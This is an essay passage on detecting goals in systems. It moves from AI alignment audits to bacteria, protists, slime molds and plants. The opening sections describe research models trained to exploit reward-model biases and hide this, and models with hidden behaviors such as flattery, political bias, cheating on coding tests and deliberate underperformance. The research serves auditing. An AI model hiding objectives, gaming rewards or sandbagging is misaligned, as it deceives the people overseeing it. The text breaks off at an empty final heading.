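Researchers who look for a goal in an ordinary model have no known answer to check their findings against. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a model to have a hidden objective and had other researchers look for it. The objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's responses during training. Marks's team first trained the model on invented documents that described biases in reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Then they trained it to exploit some of these biases and to keep quiet about them. The model also began to exploit biases from the documents that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. For example, it ended poems with a rhyme about the poem. This suggests that it had a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a collection of habits.

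*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes how three of four teams found a model's objective. Those three could examine the model's internals and search its training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. The result therefore doesn't show whether the teams could have found the objective from the internals alone.

Lindsey's team later found a feature in this model that represented the biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only 1 of 100 cases when they gave the model the same text without the conversation format. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability of the extra rhyme fell from about 48 to 12 percent in one example. Adding chocolate was partly a habit. Most of the influence toward it came from cooking features that didn't depend on the biases at all, perhaps because the model had been trained directly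 to add chocolate. A model can thus do one thing to pursue a goal and another mostly out of habit, even when both serve the same goal.

*AuditBench* repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some favor Russia's interests when discussing policy, and others flatter the user. An AI investigator examined each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. When the investigator could only converse with the models, it found the behavior in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many text fragments for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. The tools for examining the models' internals did worse than the best tool.

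The tools' effect depended on how the audited models had learned to hide their behavior. They raised the investigator's success rate from about 40 to 47 percent on the easiest group, but lowered it by almost 4 points on the models trained most strongly against confessing. One tool altered activations to make the models more honest, but the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Another correctly identified features related to programming contests in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

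Sheshadri and colleagues say that their investigator needed a lot of help to use its tools well and that more capable investigators may do better. The ranking could also change for a model that hides its behavior from anyone who talks to it. They cite another audit in which conversation alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Finding a behavior also isn't the same as finding a goal. One of the 14 behaviors is getting more and more cheerful in long conversations, and a model that does this may not be trying to bring anything about.

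### The same goal in different networks

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that searching for goals inside a network can work in general. Their first objection is multiple realizability, the idea that different mechanisms can produce the same thing. Two systems might both be directed toward cheese through completely different internal mechanisms, and a single system might have several. Othello-GPT is an example of a single system with several mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, it often settled on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the complete board appeared, which suggests that it also uses shortcuts that don't rely on the complete board.

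To support the objection, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the points came from different places. They trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and the researchers concluded that networks don't encode goals directly.

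The experiment shows much less than that. The probes received raw weights, and networks that do exactly the same thing can have completely different weights. A linear network with two layers computes $W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $M$ of the right size,

$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 M^{-1})(M W_1)\,x$$

so we can scramble the weights in infinitely many ways without changing a single output. A simple probe that compares weights one by one across separately trained networks may fail for this reason alone. The probes for Othello and Sokoban had an easier task, because they read activations, and each read them from a single network. The mechanistic approach that Rajcic and Søgaard criticize also used activations. And it is a stretch to call sorting points a goal, since the networks take no actions that lead to an outcome.

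The objection is stronger against a general goal detector. A probe trained on one company's model may be useless on another's, or on the next version of the same model. But different networks sometimes find similar solutions to the same problem. The seven models that learned Othello had very similar features for the board, a result that Søgaard himself helped to establish.

### Progress toward a goal

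Rajcic and Søgaard also suggest that a system may pursue goals without representing any particular one. They cite a 2024 study in which Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues recorded neurons in the frontal cortex of mice. The mice learned many tasks in which they visited a repeating series of places for water. The structure stayed the same, but the places changed with each task. Most of the neurons tracked progress toward the next goal. For example, a neuron might fire halfway to the goal, regardless of the goal's distance or location. A researcher looking only for neurons that represented specific places could have overlooked this pattern.

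The mice may still have represented where they were going. El-Gaby and colleagues found that some of these neurons were also tied to particular steps in the task, and that together they encoded the steps still to come. The study is a reason to look for more kinds of representation. In the grid experiments, probes could estimate GPT-OSS-20B's distance from the goal with an average error of about three steps. This is a rough measure of progress, but nobody has shown that the model uses this information.

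Rajcic and Søgaard's other main objection, which they call externalism, is that part of a goal may lie outside the system, as with their mouse that was aware only of something yellow. In another of their examples, a therapist tells a client that she is really searching for recognition. If the therapist is right, the client has been pursuing something she didn't have in mind, and an observer might need to know about her life to identify it. A probe could still help predict what she will do next, but it might not reveal what would satisfy her.

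A system can also use information stored outside itself to pursue a goal. A slime mold avoids places it has already searched by sensing the slime it left there, and an AI agent may keep its plan in a file that it rereads before each step. A probe may then be correct in finding no long-term plan in the agent's activations, even though the plan exists in the file. An evaluator can treat the file as part of the system and patch it, swapping in a different plan to see whether the agent carries it out.

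## Bacteria, protists and slime molds

The slime mold that avoids its own trail has no neurons, and neither do bacteria or protists, a loose group of mostly single-celled organisms that includes amoebas. Biologists have argued for more than a century about whether such organisms pursue goals, make decisions or learn.

Their size may explain part of the disagreement. In 1906 the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings wrote that if *Amoeba* were big enough to meet in everyday life, people would credit it with hunger and desire on the same basis as a dog. Money (2026) quotes this in *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution* to support the idea that cells are intelligent. But it supports a skeptic about equally well, because people also saw fear in Heider and Simmel's triangles, which have no feelings.

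### How a bacterium finds sugar

The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims toward certain chemicals, a behavior called chemotaxis. It has a few long filaments that rotate like propellers. *Reassessing the Standard Chemotaxis Framework for Understanding Biased Migration in Helicobacter pylori* explains that the filaments normally turn counterclockwise, which gathers them into a bundle and pushes the cell along a fairly straight "run". When some of them switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles", then sets off in a new, largely random direction.

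Lecuit's *Cellular Motility* reproduces single-cell tracks that Howard Berg and Douglas Brown published in 1972. One ordinary cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds. A mutant that couldn't do chemotaxis made one run that lasted its entire 7.2-second track.

The ordinary cell drifts toward sugar on average without steering. It tumbles less often when conditions are improving, so its runs toward sugar last longer than its runs away from it.

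To swim toward a chemical that attracts it, a bacterium has to detect whether the concentration is increasing as it moves. It could compare the concentrations at its front and back, or compare the present concentration with an earlier one. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, tested which it does by suddenly moving bacteria from one uniform concentration to another, so that the front and back of each cell were in the same concentration. The bacteria still tumbled after a sudden decrease and swam unusually smoothly after a sudden increase, so they must have been comparing the present with the past.

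The comparison goes back about four seconds. According to *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986), the cell responds to the difference between the past second and the three seconds before it. Suppose the concentration is now $c$ and has been rising steadily by $g$ per second. The average over the past second is $c - 0.5g$ and the average over the three seconds before that is $c - 2.5g$, so the difference is

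$$(c - 0.5g) - (c - 2.5g) = 2g$$

In this simplified version, the result depends on how fast the concentration is rising, not on how high it is. A cell in a rich solution can therefore still look for a richer one.

Chemical changes to the receptors provide the memory. When an attractant binds to a receptor, it lowers the activity of an enzyme called CheA. This reduces the amount of active CheY, a protein that makes the motors turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles less. Another enzyme, CheR, then adds chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which raises CheA's activity again, while CheB removes the tags when activity is high. *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* notes that these changes lag behind the stimulus. The number of tags therefore reflects the recent past, while attractant binding reflects the present. Mutants without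 CheR and CheB still respond to the past second much as normal cells do, but they don't compare it with what came before.

A much longer memory would probably be useless for this purpose. Berg and Brown estimated that random jostling by water molecules turns a cell-sized sphere by about $29\sqrt{t}$ degrees in $t$ seconds. After ten seconds that is over 90 degrees, so what the cell detected ten seconds ago has little to do with the direction it is swimming now.

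In 1967, John Armstrong, Julius Adler and Margaret Dahl provided good evidence that bacteria gather around food through chemotaxis, movement guided by chemicals, rather than by swimming at random and multiplying where the food is. They studied 40 mutants that swam normally but showed no chemotaxis. On a plate of soft nutrient jelly, normal bacteria use up one nutrient after another and spread outward in sharp rings, but the mutants formed no rings. One mutant studied in detail consumed the amino acid serine perfectly well but spread only a few millimeters overnight, about as far as random swimming would predict.

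### Sugar the cell can't use

We might conclude that *E. coli* is looking for food. Many biologists in the 1960s thought the bacterium detected food by the energy the food gave it. Adler tested this in a 1969 paper, which Lecuit reproduces in part. He put a thin glass tube of a test chemical into a suspension of bacteria, waited an hour, and counted the bacteria that had entered the tube.

Mutants that lacked the three enzymes needed to digest galactose, a sugar, were still strongly attracted to it. Glycerol attracted hardly any bacteria, though *E. coli* grows well on it. Serine attracted a great many, but pyruvate, which the cell makes from serine and readily burns for energy, attracted none. Adler also found mutants that digested a chemical normally but no longer swam toward it. He concluded that the bacteria detect the chemicals themselves, with at least five kinds of receptor.

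If we describe the goal as food, we wrongly predict that normal bacteria will swim toward glycerol and that the mutants will ignore galactose. If we describe it as more of certain chemicals, we predict both behaviors correctly. Millikan would probably still say that the receptors are there to find food and that the mutants are making a mistake, as she would say of a magnetic bacterium that follows a bar magnet to its death. Her account explains why the receptors exist, but an experimenter who wants to predict where the bacteria will go needs Adler's description.

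The galactose experiment resembles outcome devaluation because the cells pursue the sugar even though it has become useless to them. However, a rat in a devaluation experiment has the chance to learn that a pellet now makes it sick. The bacterium's system for comparing the last second with the three before it cannot store the fact that galactose never fed the cell.

Energy does matter for some kinds of bacterial navigation. *Bacterial aerotaxis* describes another *E. coli* receptor, Aer, that responds to energy levels inside the cell and helps guide the cell toward oxygen. *Twists and turns* recounts how Rod Clayton argued in the 1950s, from experiments on a photosynthetic bacterium, that chemotaxis is linked to metabolic need. The idea lost support in the late 1960s, though Clayton may have been right about his own species. So we can't assume that Adler's result, which concerns particular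 attractants in *E. coli*, holds for every bacterium, or even for everything *E. coli* swims toward.

*E. coli* also has memories that last much longer than four seconds. Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* reports on a 2026 study by Josiah Kratz, Shiladitya Banerjee and colleagues, who tracked single cells as nutrients alternated between plentiful and scarce. Cells that had been through rapid changes adjusted their growth better than cells from more stable conditions. This effect of past conditions is weak evidence of a goal, because a stock of useful proteins left over from the last change might produce it, much as a stove that is still warm heats up faster.

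### Stentor and the wrong species

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped single cell, just visible to the naked eye, that anchors itself to pond debris and draws in food with beating hairs called cilia. Jennings repeatedly squirted carmine, a red powder, at its mouth. He reported that the cell first bent away, then changed the beating of its cilia, then contracted onto its base, and finally let go and swam off. Jennings thought that even a single cell could make decisions, because this one changed its response while the stimulus stayed the same. His opponent Jacques Loeb insisted that life was merely physical chemistry.

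In 1967 Reynierse and Walsh reported that they couldn't reproduce the sequence. They were behaviorists and tried to interpret it as classical conditioning, with a prod from a needle as the signal for carmine. They couldn't get *S. roeseli*, so they used *Stentor coeruleus*, which strongly prefers to swim. It swam away soon after the carmine arrived, whatever they did. Specialists nevertheless took the result to refute Jennings.

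In *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote* (2019), Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena repeated the experiment with the right species, *S. roeseli*, but carmine rarely had any effect. When they switched to tiny plastic beads in a solution of sodium azide, a poison, they saw all four of the responses Jennings had reported. They remark that they could easily have concluded that his procedure didn't work.

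Few of the cells went through the whole sequence, and the order varied a lot. Among the 44 cells that showed both an early response (bending or changing their cilia) and a contraction, the early response came first in 40, compared with about 22 expected if the order were random. All of the cells that let go, also 44, had contracted first, but this is weaker evidence of an order than it seems, because nearly every cell that stayed in place contracted too.

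Dexter and colleagues considered whether the cells were picking up hidden cues, as Clever Hans did. They released beads on no fixed schedule, adding more when a cell seemed to have settled, so their choices could have influenced the results. They argue that this could have produced the sequence only if they had unconsciously learned how to elicit it, which is implausible. In one rare case, two cells received the same burst of beads and reacted differently.

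Their most surprising finding concerns the choice between contracting again and leaving. If a cell leaves with probability $p$ after each contraction, the share still attached after $k$ contractions is

$$(1-p)^k$$

The data fit this very well with $p = 0.5$. A cell that had contracted five times was about as likely to leave after the next contraction as one that had contracted once.

This makes the last step look less like a decision based on experience, because a cell that leaves at random, as if by a coin toss, needs no record of earlier failures. We might have expected it to become more likely to leave the longer it kept contracting without relief. The order of the earlier responses is harder to explain without some lasting change inside the cell. So Jennings described *Stentor*'s behavior correctly, but his explanation of it may not be right.

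It also isn't clear that the cell changes its response because the previous one failed. An experimenter could test this by stopping the beads for some cells whenever they bend, and giving other cells the same bursts of beads regardless of what they do. If cells contract only after bending has failed, only the second group should contract.

*Stentor coeruleus* is the *Stentor* species usually used to study habituation, in which an organism stops responding to a repeated, harmless stimulus. The cell contracts when someone taps its dish but ignores the taps after enough of them. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) says that it learns with molecular machinery like that of neurons. However, the abstract of the research, *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), reports that drugs that block the production of new proteins sped up the cell's habituation, contrary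 to their effect in animals. *Stentor* and neurons may therefore be more alike in some of their molecular parts than in how those parts work together.

### Paramecium and the baited wire

Habituation involves a single stimulus. Biologists have been much more reluctant to credit single cells with associative learning, which links two things.

In the 1950s Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a platinum wire into a small well of *Paramecium*, slipper-shaped cells that eat bacteria. On some trials, she coated the wire with bacteria. More and more cells clung to it, and they kept doing so when she finally lowered a clean wire. She took this as evidence that they had learned to approach the wire because it brought food.

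*Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"* offers a simpler explanation. The coated wire leaves bacteria in the water, and the cells may gather where the bacteria are, so they may already be there when a clean wire is lowered in the same place. Comparing these cells with others exposed only to a clean wire wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the other cells' water would contain no extra bacteria.

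Other researchers later reproduced Gelber's main result but found that it disappeared if they stirred the water before the final test. Stirring spreads out the bacteria, as the critics would want, but it also jostles the cells and might disrupt anything they had learned. A better test would be to move the trained cells gently to fresh water and then lower a clean wire. Cells that had associated the wire with food should approach it there too.

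Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, argue that the criticisms of Gelber's work can be reinterpreted and that biologists should reconsider the consensus against her. In The Scientist's *Can Single Cells Learn?*, Gershman says the criticism stuck because it fit people's assumption that single cells couldn't learn. He is probably right that this assumption made biologists less demanding of the critics. Fitzpatrick makes the same complaint about Morgan's canon. But the objection about bacteria in the water would be a good one even if Gelber had worked with rats, and reinterpreting old data can't replace the missing experiment.

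Some of the other evidence for associative learning could instead reflect pseudo-conditioning, in which shocks make an organism more responsive to everything. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* describes an experiment in which *Paramecium* came to avoid a vibration after receiving it together with electric shocks, but warns that the experiment didn't rule out pseudo-conditioning. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* describes similar training with a tone and a shock, after which ciliates (the group that includes *Stentor* and *Paramecium*) remembered the tone for at least a day. They also seemed to distinguish tones of 300 and 500 hertz. If that result holds up, it is good evidence against pseudo-conditioning, since a cell that had only become more responsive should react to both tones. However, other attempts to condition ciliates with shock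 or heat found no association.

A Harvard team has tested *S. coeruleus* for associative learning, using taps. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* presents the 2026 result as proof that a cell can learn that one event goes with another. The finding is very recent and many results in this field have failed to repeat, so "proves" is a strong word. The relevant comparison is with cells that receive the same number of each kind of tap, but at unrelated times.

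None of these experiments would by itself establish that an organism has a goal. A paramecium that avoids a vibration after training may have acquired a new reflex. To count as goal-directed in Heyes and Dickinson's sense, it would also have to stop avoiding the vibration once avoidance no longer brought anything it wanted.

### The slime mold in the maze

The slime mold *Physarum polycephalum* spends much of its life as a single cell that has many nuclei and can spread over several square centimeters. *The role of noise in self-organized decision making* describes its body as a network of tubes. The tube walls contract about every two minutes, pushing fluid back and forth. The organism can rebuild the whole network within hours.

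In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let a slime mold fill a maze and put food at the two exits. It withdrew from the dead ends and the longer routes until a single thick tube connected the food by the shortest path. People often say that it "solved the maze", but it didn't have to search for a way through, as a mouse would, because it already filled every route and only had to keep some parts of itself and withdraw the rest.

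Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007), in *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding*, proposed a mechanism. Suppose a tube of length $L_{ij}$ connects junctions $i$ and $j$, where the pressures are $p_i$ and $p_j$. Its conductivity $D_{ij}$ is how easily fluid passes through it, which increases steeply with its width. The flow through it is

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{D_{ij}}{L_{ij}}\,(p_i - p_j)$$

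and the tube adapts according to

$$\frac{dD_{ij}}{dt} = f(|Q_{ij}|) - D_{ij}$$

where $f$ increases with the flow. The first term thickens a tube that carries a lot of fluid, and the second makes every tube shrink if nothing maintains it.

We can see why this finds the shorter path by considering two tubes of lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$ between the same two pieces of food. Both have the same pressure difference $P$ across them. If $f$ is simply equal to the flow, each tube changes at the rate

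$$\frac{dD_k}{dt} = D_k\left(\frac{P}{L_k} - 1\right)$$

The shorter tube always grows faster or shrinks more slowly, because $P/L_k$ is larger for it. Suppose the lengths are 1 and 2, both tubes start with a conductivity of 1, and one unit of fluid flows through the pair per unit of time. The pressure difference $P$ is then 2/3, the short tube carries two thirds of the fluid, and the long one shrinks twice as fast. As both narrow, $P$ rises toward 1. At that value the short tube stops shrinking, while the long one continues until it is gone.

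Each tube in this model responds only to the fluid passing through it. This produces the shortest path, even though no part of the model compares the lengths of whole routes.

Miyaji, Ohnishi and colleagues (2008), in *Failure to the shortest path decision of an adaptive transport network*, note that with this linear version of $f$, the model provably finds the shortest path in any planar network. The real slime mold sometimes fails to find it, for example when two tubes run directly between the same junctions.

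"Finding the shortest path" is also too simple a description of the slime mold's goal, because slime molds avoid light, which harms them. In *Minimum-risk path finding by an adaptive amoebal network*, Nakagaki, Iima and colleagues (2007) lit part of the area between two pieces of food, and the tube changed its route to follow the path with the lowest total risk. They measured the risk of each place by how strongly the organism moves away from light of that brightness. In the dark, every place carries the same risk, so the least risky path is also the shortest, and a dark maze can't be used to distinguish the two goals. As with the agent that ran past the coin, the solution is to test the organism in conditions where the two goals lead to different paths.

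### A memory outside the body

In 2012, Chris Reid and colleagues gave slime molds a harder problem by placing a U-shaped barrier between the organism and some sugar, with the open side toward the organism. Sugar spread through the jelly underneath, so moving toward the strongest smell led into the dead end. Robot designers use the same trap because a robot that only heads toward its target gets stuck in it.

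On clean jelly, where their own slime marked where they had been, 96 percent of the slime molds escaped the trap and reached the sugar. When the researchers covered the jelly with slime beforehand, only 33 percent did. The coating made the slime molds' own trails useless, because new ground now seemed the same as old ground. It might also have slowed them down or discouraged them from moving. But in a separate test, slime molds choosing between two arms strongly preferred the one without slime, which suggests that they normally escaped by avoiding old ground.

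The slime mold's memory of where it had been was the slime it left on the jelly. To use it, the organism needed only two simple tendencies, moving toward sugar and away from slime. Researchers who looked only inside the organism could have recorded every tube and contraction and correctly concluded that it held no map of the places it had visited. They might then have wrongly predicted that it would stay in the trap.

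*Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* defines learning as a change in a system's internal state in response to stimuli, followed by an appropriate change in behavior. A slime mold can turn away from its own slime trail without changing internally, so this definition wouldn't count that as learning. That may be a sensible way to use the word, but we have to include the trail to understand what the organism can achieve.

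Slime molds have internal memories too. According to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, tubes near food release a substance that softens their walls and widens them. The resulting pattern of thick and thin tubes records where the food was and affects how the organism responds to its next meal. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* reports that slime molds can learn to ignore unpleasant chemicals and can pass such learned responses to others by fusing with them. An observer who finds one kind of memory therefore has no reason to think it is the only one.

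### Choosing between two arms

In a two-armed bandit problem, someone has to choose repeatedly between two options without knowing which gives the larger reward. Trying both takes time, but settling too early risks choosing the worse one. In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) gave slime molds this problem by scattering food along two arms, with more on one. The slime molds compared the arms over repeated samples, taking account of both how often they found food and how much there was.

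They then compared several rules the slime mold might be following by how well each predicted its behavior. In the rule that best predicted it, the slime mold exploits each arm in proportion to the reward that arm has given so far. This is more complicated than a simple reflex but much simpler than calculating the best possible strategy.

Behavioral scores are more useful for comparing explanations of the slime mold's behavior than for deciding whether it is an agent or a device. The hypothesis that it wants the most food predicts that it will end up mainly on the better arm. The proportional rule predicts this too, along with how much effort it will keep spending on the worse arm. Scoring the slime mold against perfect play would count that effort as error, though it may be useful where food runs out or moves.

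### Does a known mechanism remove the goal?

Biologists can trace the path from receptor to motor in *E. coli* in great detail, and no part of it represents a goal. The equations for the slime mold's tubes don't include one either. One reaction is to conclude that the mechanism explains the behavior without a goal. *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators* explains the slime mold's problem solving by changes in its rhythmic contractions, and someone who follows Morgan's canon could accept that explanation without adding a goal. Rivers also deepen the channels that carry most of their water, and nobody attributes a goal to them.

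The opposite reaction is that the mechanism explains how the organism pursues its goal. *On Having No Head* argues that the slime mold's internal dynamics implement decision-making and offers these dynamics as a starting point for understanding goal-directed activity in cells, bodies and whole organisms. Part of its argument is that the organism physically carries out a kind of minimization. Minimization can't be enough to establish goal-directedness, because a marble in a bowl also minimizes its height.

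A better argument for attributing a goal is that everything that pursues one has some mechanism. A full account of a chess program would list its operations, and none of them would be "try to win". The same is presumably true of the neurons of a person looking for their keys. If a complete explanation of a system's mechanism ruled out a goal, we could attribute goals only to systems we didn't fully understand.

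Skeptics can accept this and still ask what distinguishes the bacterium from the river. Nagel's orthogonality helps answer this. Removing the enzymes CheR and CheB from *E. coli* leaves it able to swim but unable to compare the present with the past, much like the torpedo with its wire cut. The correction is a separate part of the system, which evolution could have built differently. Stomach-dwelling species of *Helicobacter* lack both enzymes. In the slime mold, the softening of the walls is separate from the physics of the flow, since the same fluid in glass tubes would never find the shortest path. A river's flow is harder to separate from the deepening of its channel, so the river is more like the marble.

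*E. coli* does less well by Kenton and colleagues' test, because Adler's mutants didn't adapt when they got nothing from galactose. It is mainly the bacterium's lineage that can adapt in this way. In *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network*, bacteria that lacked some of the usual components partly regained chemotaxis by evolving. On this view, a single *E. coli* has a mechanism for reaching certain chemicals, and evolution adjusted that mechanism to food.

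Knowing the mechanism changes what we should use the goal for. We can guess a slime mold's route through a new maze much more quickly by looking for the shortest safe path than by solving an equation for every tube. But we couldn't predict from the goal alone that two tubes between the same junctions will cause mistakes, or that a little slime on the jelly will leave most of the organisms stuck in a trap they would otherwise escape.

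## Plants and the dispute over whether they learn

Unlike slime molds, plants stay in place and act mostly by growing, over hours or days, in response to light, touch, gravity and chemicals. In *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, Vishton and Bartosh (2025) point out that this slowness leads many people to think of plants as inanimate objects. People need a camera to see most plant movements, but there are exceptions, such as *Mimosa pudica*, the "sensitive plant", which folds its leaflets within a second or two of a touch.

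### What time-lapse film adds

Vishton and Bartosh photographed a group of Mimosa plants every 20 seconds. A full day produced 4,320 pictures, which play in less than two and a half minutes at 30 frames per second. At that speed, viewers can see that plants that seem to stand still sway day and night.

The growing tip of a climbing bean circles as it rises, a movement called circumnutation that on film looks like someone feeling around in the dark for a handrail. *Autonomously shaping natural climbing plants* attributes the circling to unequal growth on different sides of the stem, caused by reversible differences in how much water the cells hold. *Plant nutation relies on steady propagation of spatially asymmetric growth pattern* describes a similar movement in the leaves of the star fruit tree, which swing back and forth every one and a half to four hours as they lengthen. These leaves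 can't be searching for a support, because the star fruit tree doesn't climb.

Speeding up a film makes a plant's movement fast enough that people readily see purpose in it, as Heider and Simmel's viewers did with moving triangles, but it adds no information about the plant. The recording is more useful as a measurement, because researchers can use it to compare how a plant moves under different conditions.

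In *The dynamics of plant nutation*, Raja, Silva and colleagues (2020) compared the movements of climbing beans with and without a pole nearby. They measured how regular, predictable and complex the movements were, because earlier research had linked these properties to adaptively controlled motion. They concluded that a nearby support influences the pattern of movement. Peas may respond to supports in a more specific way. According to *Artificial and biological supports are different for pea plants*, Guerra and colleagues found that pea plants changed the direction of their circling to approach a support, and adjusted the speed and spread of their tendrils to its thickness.

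If plants consistently move differently near a pole, they must be detecting something about it, but it could be the shade, the reflected light or a change in the air. An experimenter could separate these by using a transparent pole, or by casting a pole's shadow where there is no pole. If beans headed for the bare shadow, they would be "looking for something to climb" in the same sense that a frog snapping at plastic is "looking for flies." Moving the pole halfway through would test plasticity. A plant that changed course toward the new position would be much better evidence of a goal than one that only circled differently.

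### Mimosa leaves that stop folding

Folding its leaves probably protects Mimosa from animals that eat it, but photosynthesis falls by up to 40 percent while the leaves are closed. A plant that ignored harmless disturbances would therefore gain energy. *Habituation as optimal filtering* notes that Mimosa reopens during rain even though the drops keep hitting it.

Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014), in *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower*, tested whether *Mimosa pudica* learns to stop closing its leaves when it is dropped repeatedly without harm. They dropped 56 potted plants 15 centimeters onto foam, in seven rounds of 60 drops in a day. Half of the plants lived in dim light and half in brighter light. In the first round, leaves began to reopen after four to six drops, and by the end of the day they had stopped closing altogether. This happened faster in dim light,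 where the plants had less energy to spare.

Six days later, the plants from dim light kept their leaves as open as before, while those from brighter light had lost 23 percent of the effect. After 28 days, plants moved to the other light condition still held their leaves open.

However, the researchers measured the leaves only at the end of each full round, so the plants might have forgotten the drops and quickly got used to them again. Gagliano and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the six-day test, but add that some plants didn't fully close and others reopened after only two or three drops, which suggests that some effect of the training had lasted. But the untrained control plants got a single drop, not a round of 60. Without untrained plants of the same age that went through a full round, we can't tell how much of the later result was due to memory and how much to the plants being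 older or more settled in the growth room.

The psychologist Robert Biegler objected in 2017 that the leaves might have stopped folding because they were exhausted. The researchers had tried to rule this out by shaking each plant for five seconds after the sixth round, and the leaves folded. Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski (2017) reply in *Plants learn and remember* that an exhausted plant couldn't have done this, and they complain that Biegler offered no data of his own.

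The shake shows that the leaves could still move, but it may not rule out partial fatigue, because a tired system may ignore a weak stimulus and still respond to a strong one. *Learning in Plants* describes an older experiment with the same weakness, in which Mimosa leaflets that no longer reacted to drops of water still closed when someone touched them with a finger. The touch may simply have been a stronger stimulus. Running the experiment in both directions would solve this problem. If plants that had stopped reacting to the shake still folded when dropped, and plants that had stopped reacting to the drop still folded when shaken, a difference in strength couldn't explain both results.

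The researchers also needed to show that the plants still sensed the drops. The usual evidence is dishabituation, in which a new stimulus restores the response to the old one. Gagliano and colleagues call their shake test dishabituation, but when they dropped the plants again ten minutes later, the leaves stayed open, so the old response had not come back. The 2017 reply nevertheless says that the plants "responded again" to the drop, and treats this as proof that they could still sense it. The shake test doesn't establish this, although the plants may well have sensed the drops and ignored them.

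Recent work has made fatigue harder to dismiss. Buti, Checcucci and colleagues (2025), including Stefano Mancuso, a co-author of the 2014 study, used the same kind of drop in *The transcriptional mechanism behind Mimosa pudica leaf folding*. Leaves stopped responding within about ten minutes. In the light, dropped plants used light less efficiently for photosynthesis than undisturbed ones. The researchers suggest that a shortage of ATP, which supplies cells with energy, might limit both photosynthesis and folding, but they call this speculative because they didn't measure ATP. Efficiency was also lower after a single drop, so the decline can't by itself explain why the leaves stopped folding. *Mechanisms and Plasticity in Leaves and Leaflets in a Creeping Legume*, a study of wild plants in Costa Rica, reports evidence of mechanical exhaustion in the joint at the base of the leaf stalk after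 repeated touches. That joint lowers the whole leaf, whereas Gagliano and colleagues measured how far the leaves had closed, so one part of the plant might tire while another habituates.

Habituation is still a reasonable explanation of the 2014 results, particularly because fatigue should wear off in much less than six days. But an experiment with both controls (the reversed order and untrained plants of the same age) would settle much more than further argument over the old data.

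### Peas, a fan and a lamp

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues claimed in *Learning by Association in Plants* (2016) that pea seedlings can learn by association, like Pavlov's dogs. They grew 45 seedlings in the dark, each at the bottom of a Y-shaped tube with a small fan and a blue lamp at the top. Three times a day for three days, the fan blew for 90 minutes. The lamp came on an hour after the fan started and stayed on for an hour. For some seedlings the fan and the lamp were always on the same arm, and for the others they were always on opposite arms. The lamp changed arms in an irregular order, so only the fan's position indicated where the lamp would come on next.

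By the fourth day the seedlings were about a centimeter below the fork. The researchers left 19 of them alone in the dark, and all 19 grew into the arm where the lamp had last shone. The other 26 got the fan without the lamp, placed so that light would have been in the opposite arm if the training pattern had continued. Of the 13 trained with the fan and lamp in the same arm, 8 grew toward the fan, and of the 13 trained with them in opposite arms, 9 grew away from it.

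Seventeen of 26 seedlings went where the fan indicated, compared with none of the 19 controls. The difference is very large, but it depends on the controls. Compared with chance, the result isn't impressive, since 26 coin tosses give 17 or more heads about 8 percent of the time. In a second experiment, 11 of the 18 seedlings that the researchers trained and tested during the plants' daytime followed the fan. Together, these groups give a total of 28 of 44, which coin tosses would equal or exceed about 5 percent of the time.

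Comparing the results with chance matters because the fan may have disrupted the seedlings' growth without giving them any information. If the last light no longer influenced the seedlings and they grew into either arm at random, they would also have differed sharply from the controls. The researchers had checked that the fan was neutral by giving 30 seedlings a lamp on both arms and a fan on one, and the fan made no significant difference. This shows that moving air neither attracts nor repels seedlings, but not that it leaves the effect of an earlier light intact.

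Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants and added controls for this "fan-induced amnesia". Markel also blinded the scoring more strictly. In 2016, one experimenter scored the plants without knowing their treatment, while the one who had set up the test wrote down the results. Markel moved the plants to a bench in random order, removed the fans and lamps, and left the room while someone with no other part in the experiment scored the plants.

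The p-values below give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the fan had no effect:

| Position of fan in training | 2016: plants with fan / without | p | 2020: plants with fan / without | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same arm as lamp | 13 / 10 | 0.0027 | 61 / 60 | 0.335 |
| Opposite arm | 13 / 9 | 0.0017 | 42 / 40 | 0.387 |

Markel found no sign of learning, but the plants without a fan also behaved differently from those in the 2016 study. They grew only slightly more often toward the light's last position than away from it. Markel excluded about 40 percent of the plants, mostly because they reached the fork too early or too late. The 2016 paper doesn't mention any exclusions.

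### What the failed repetition means

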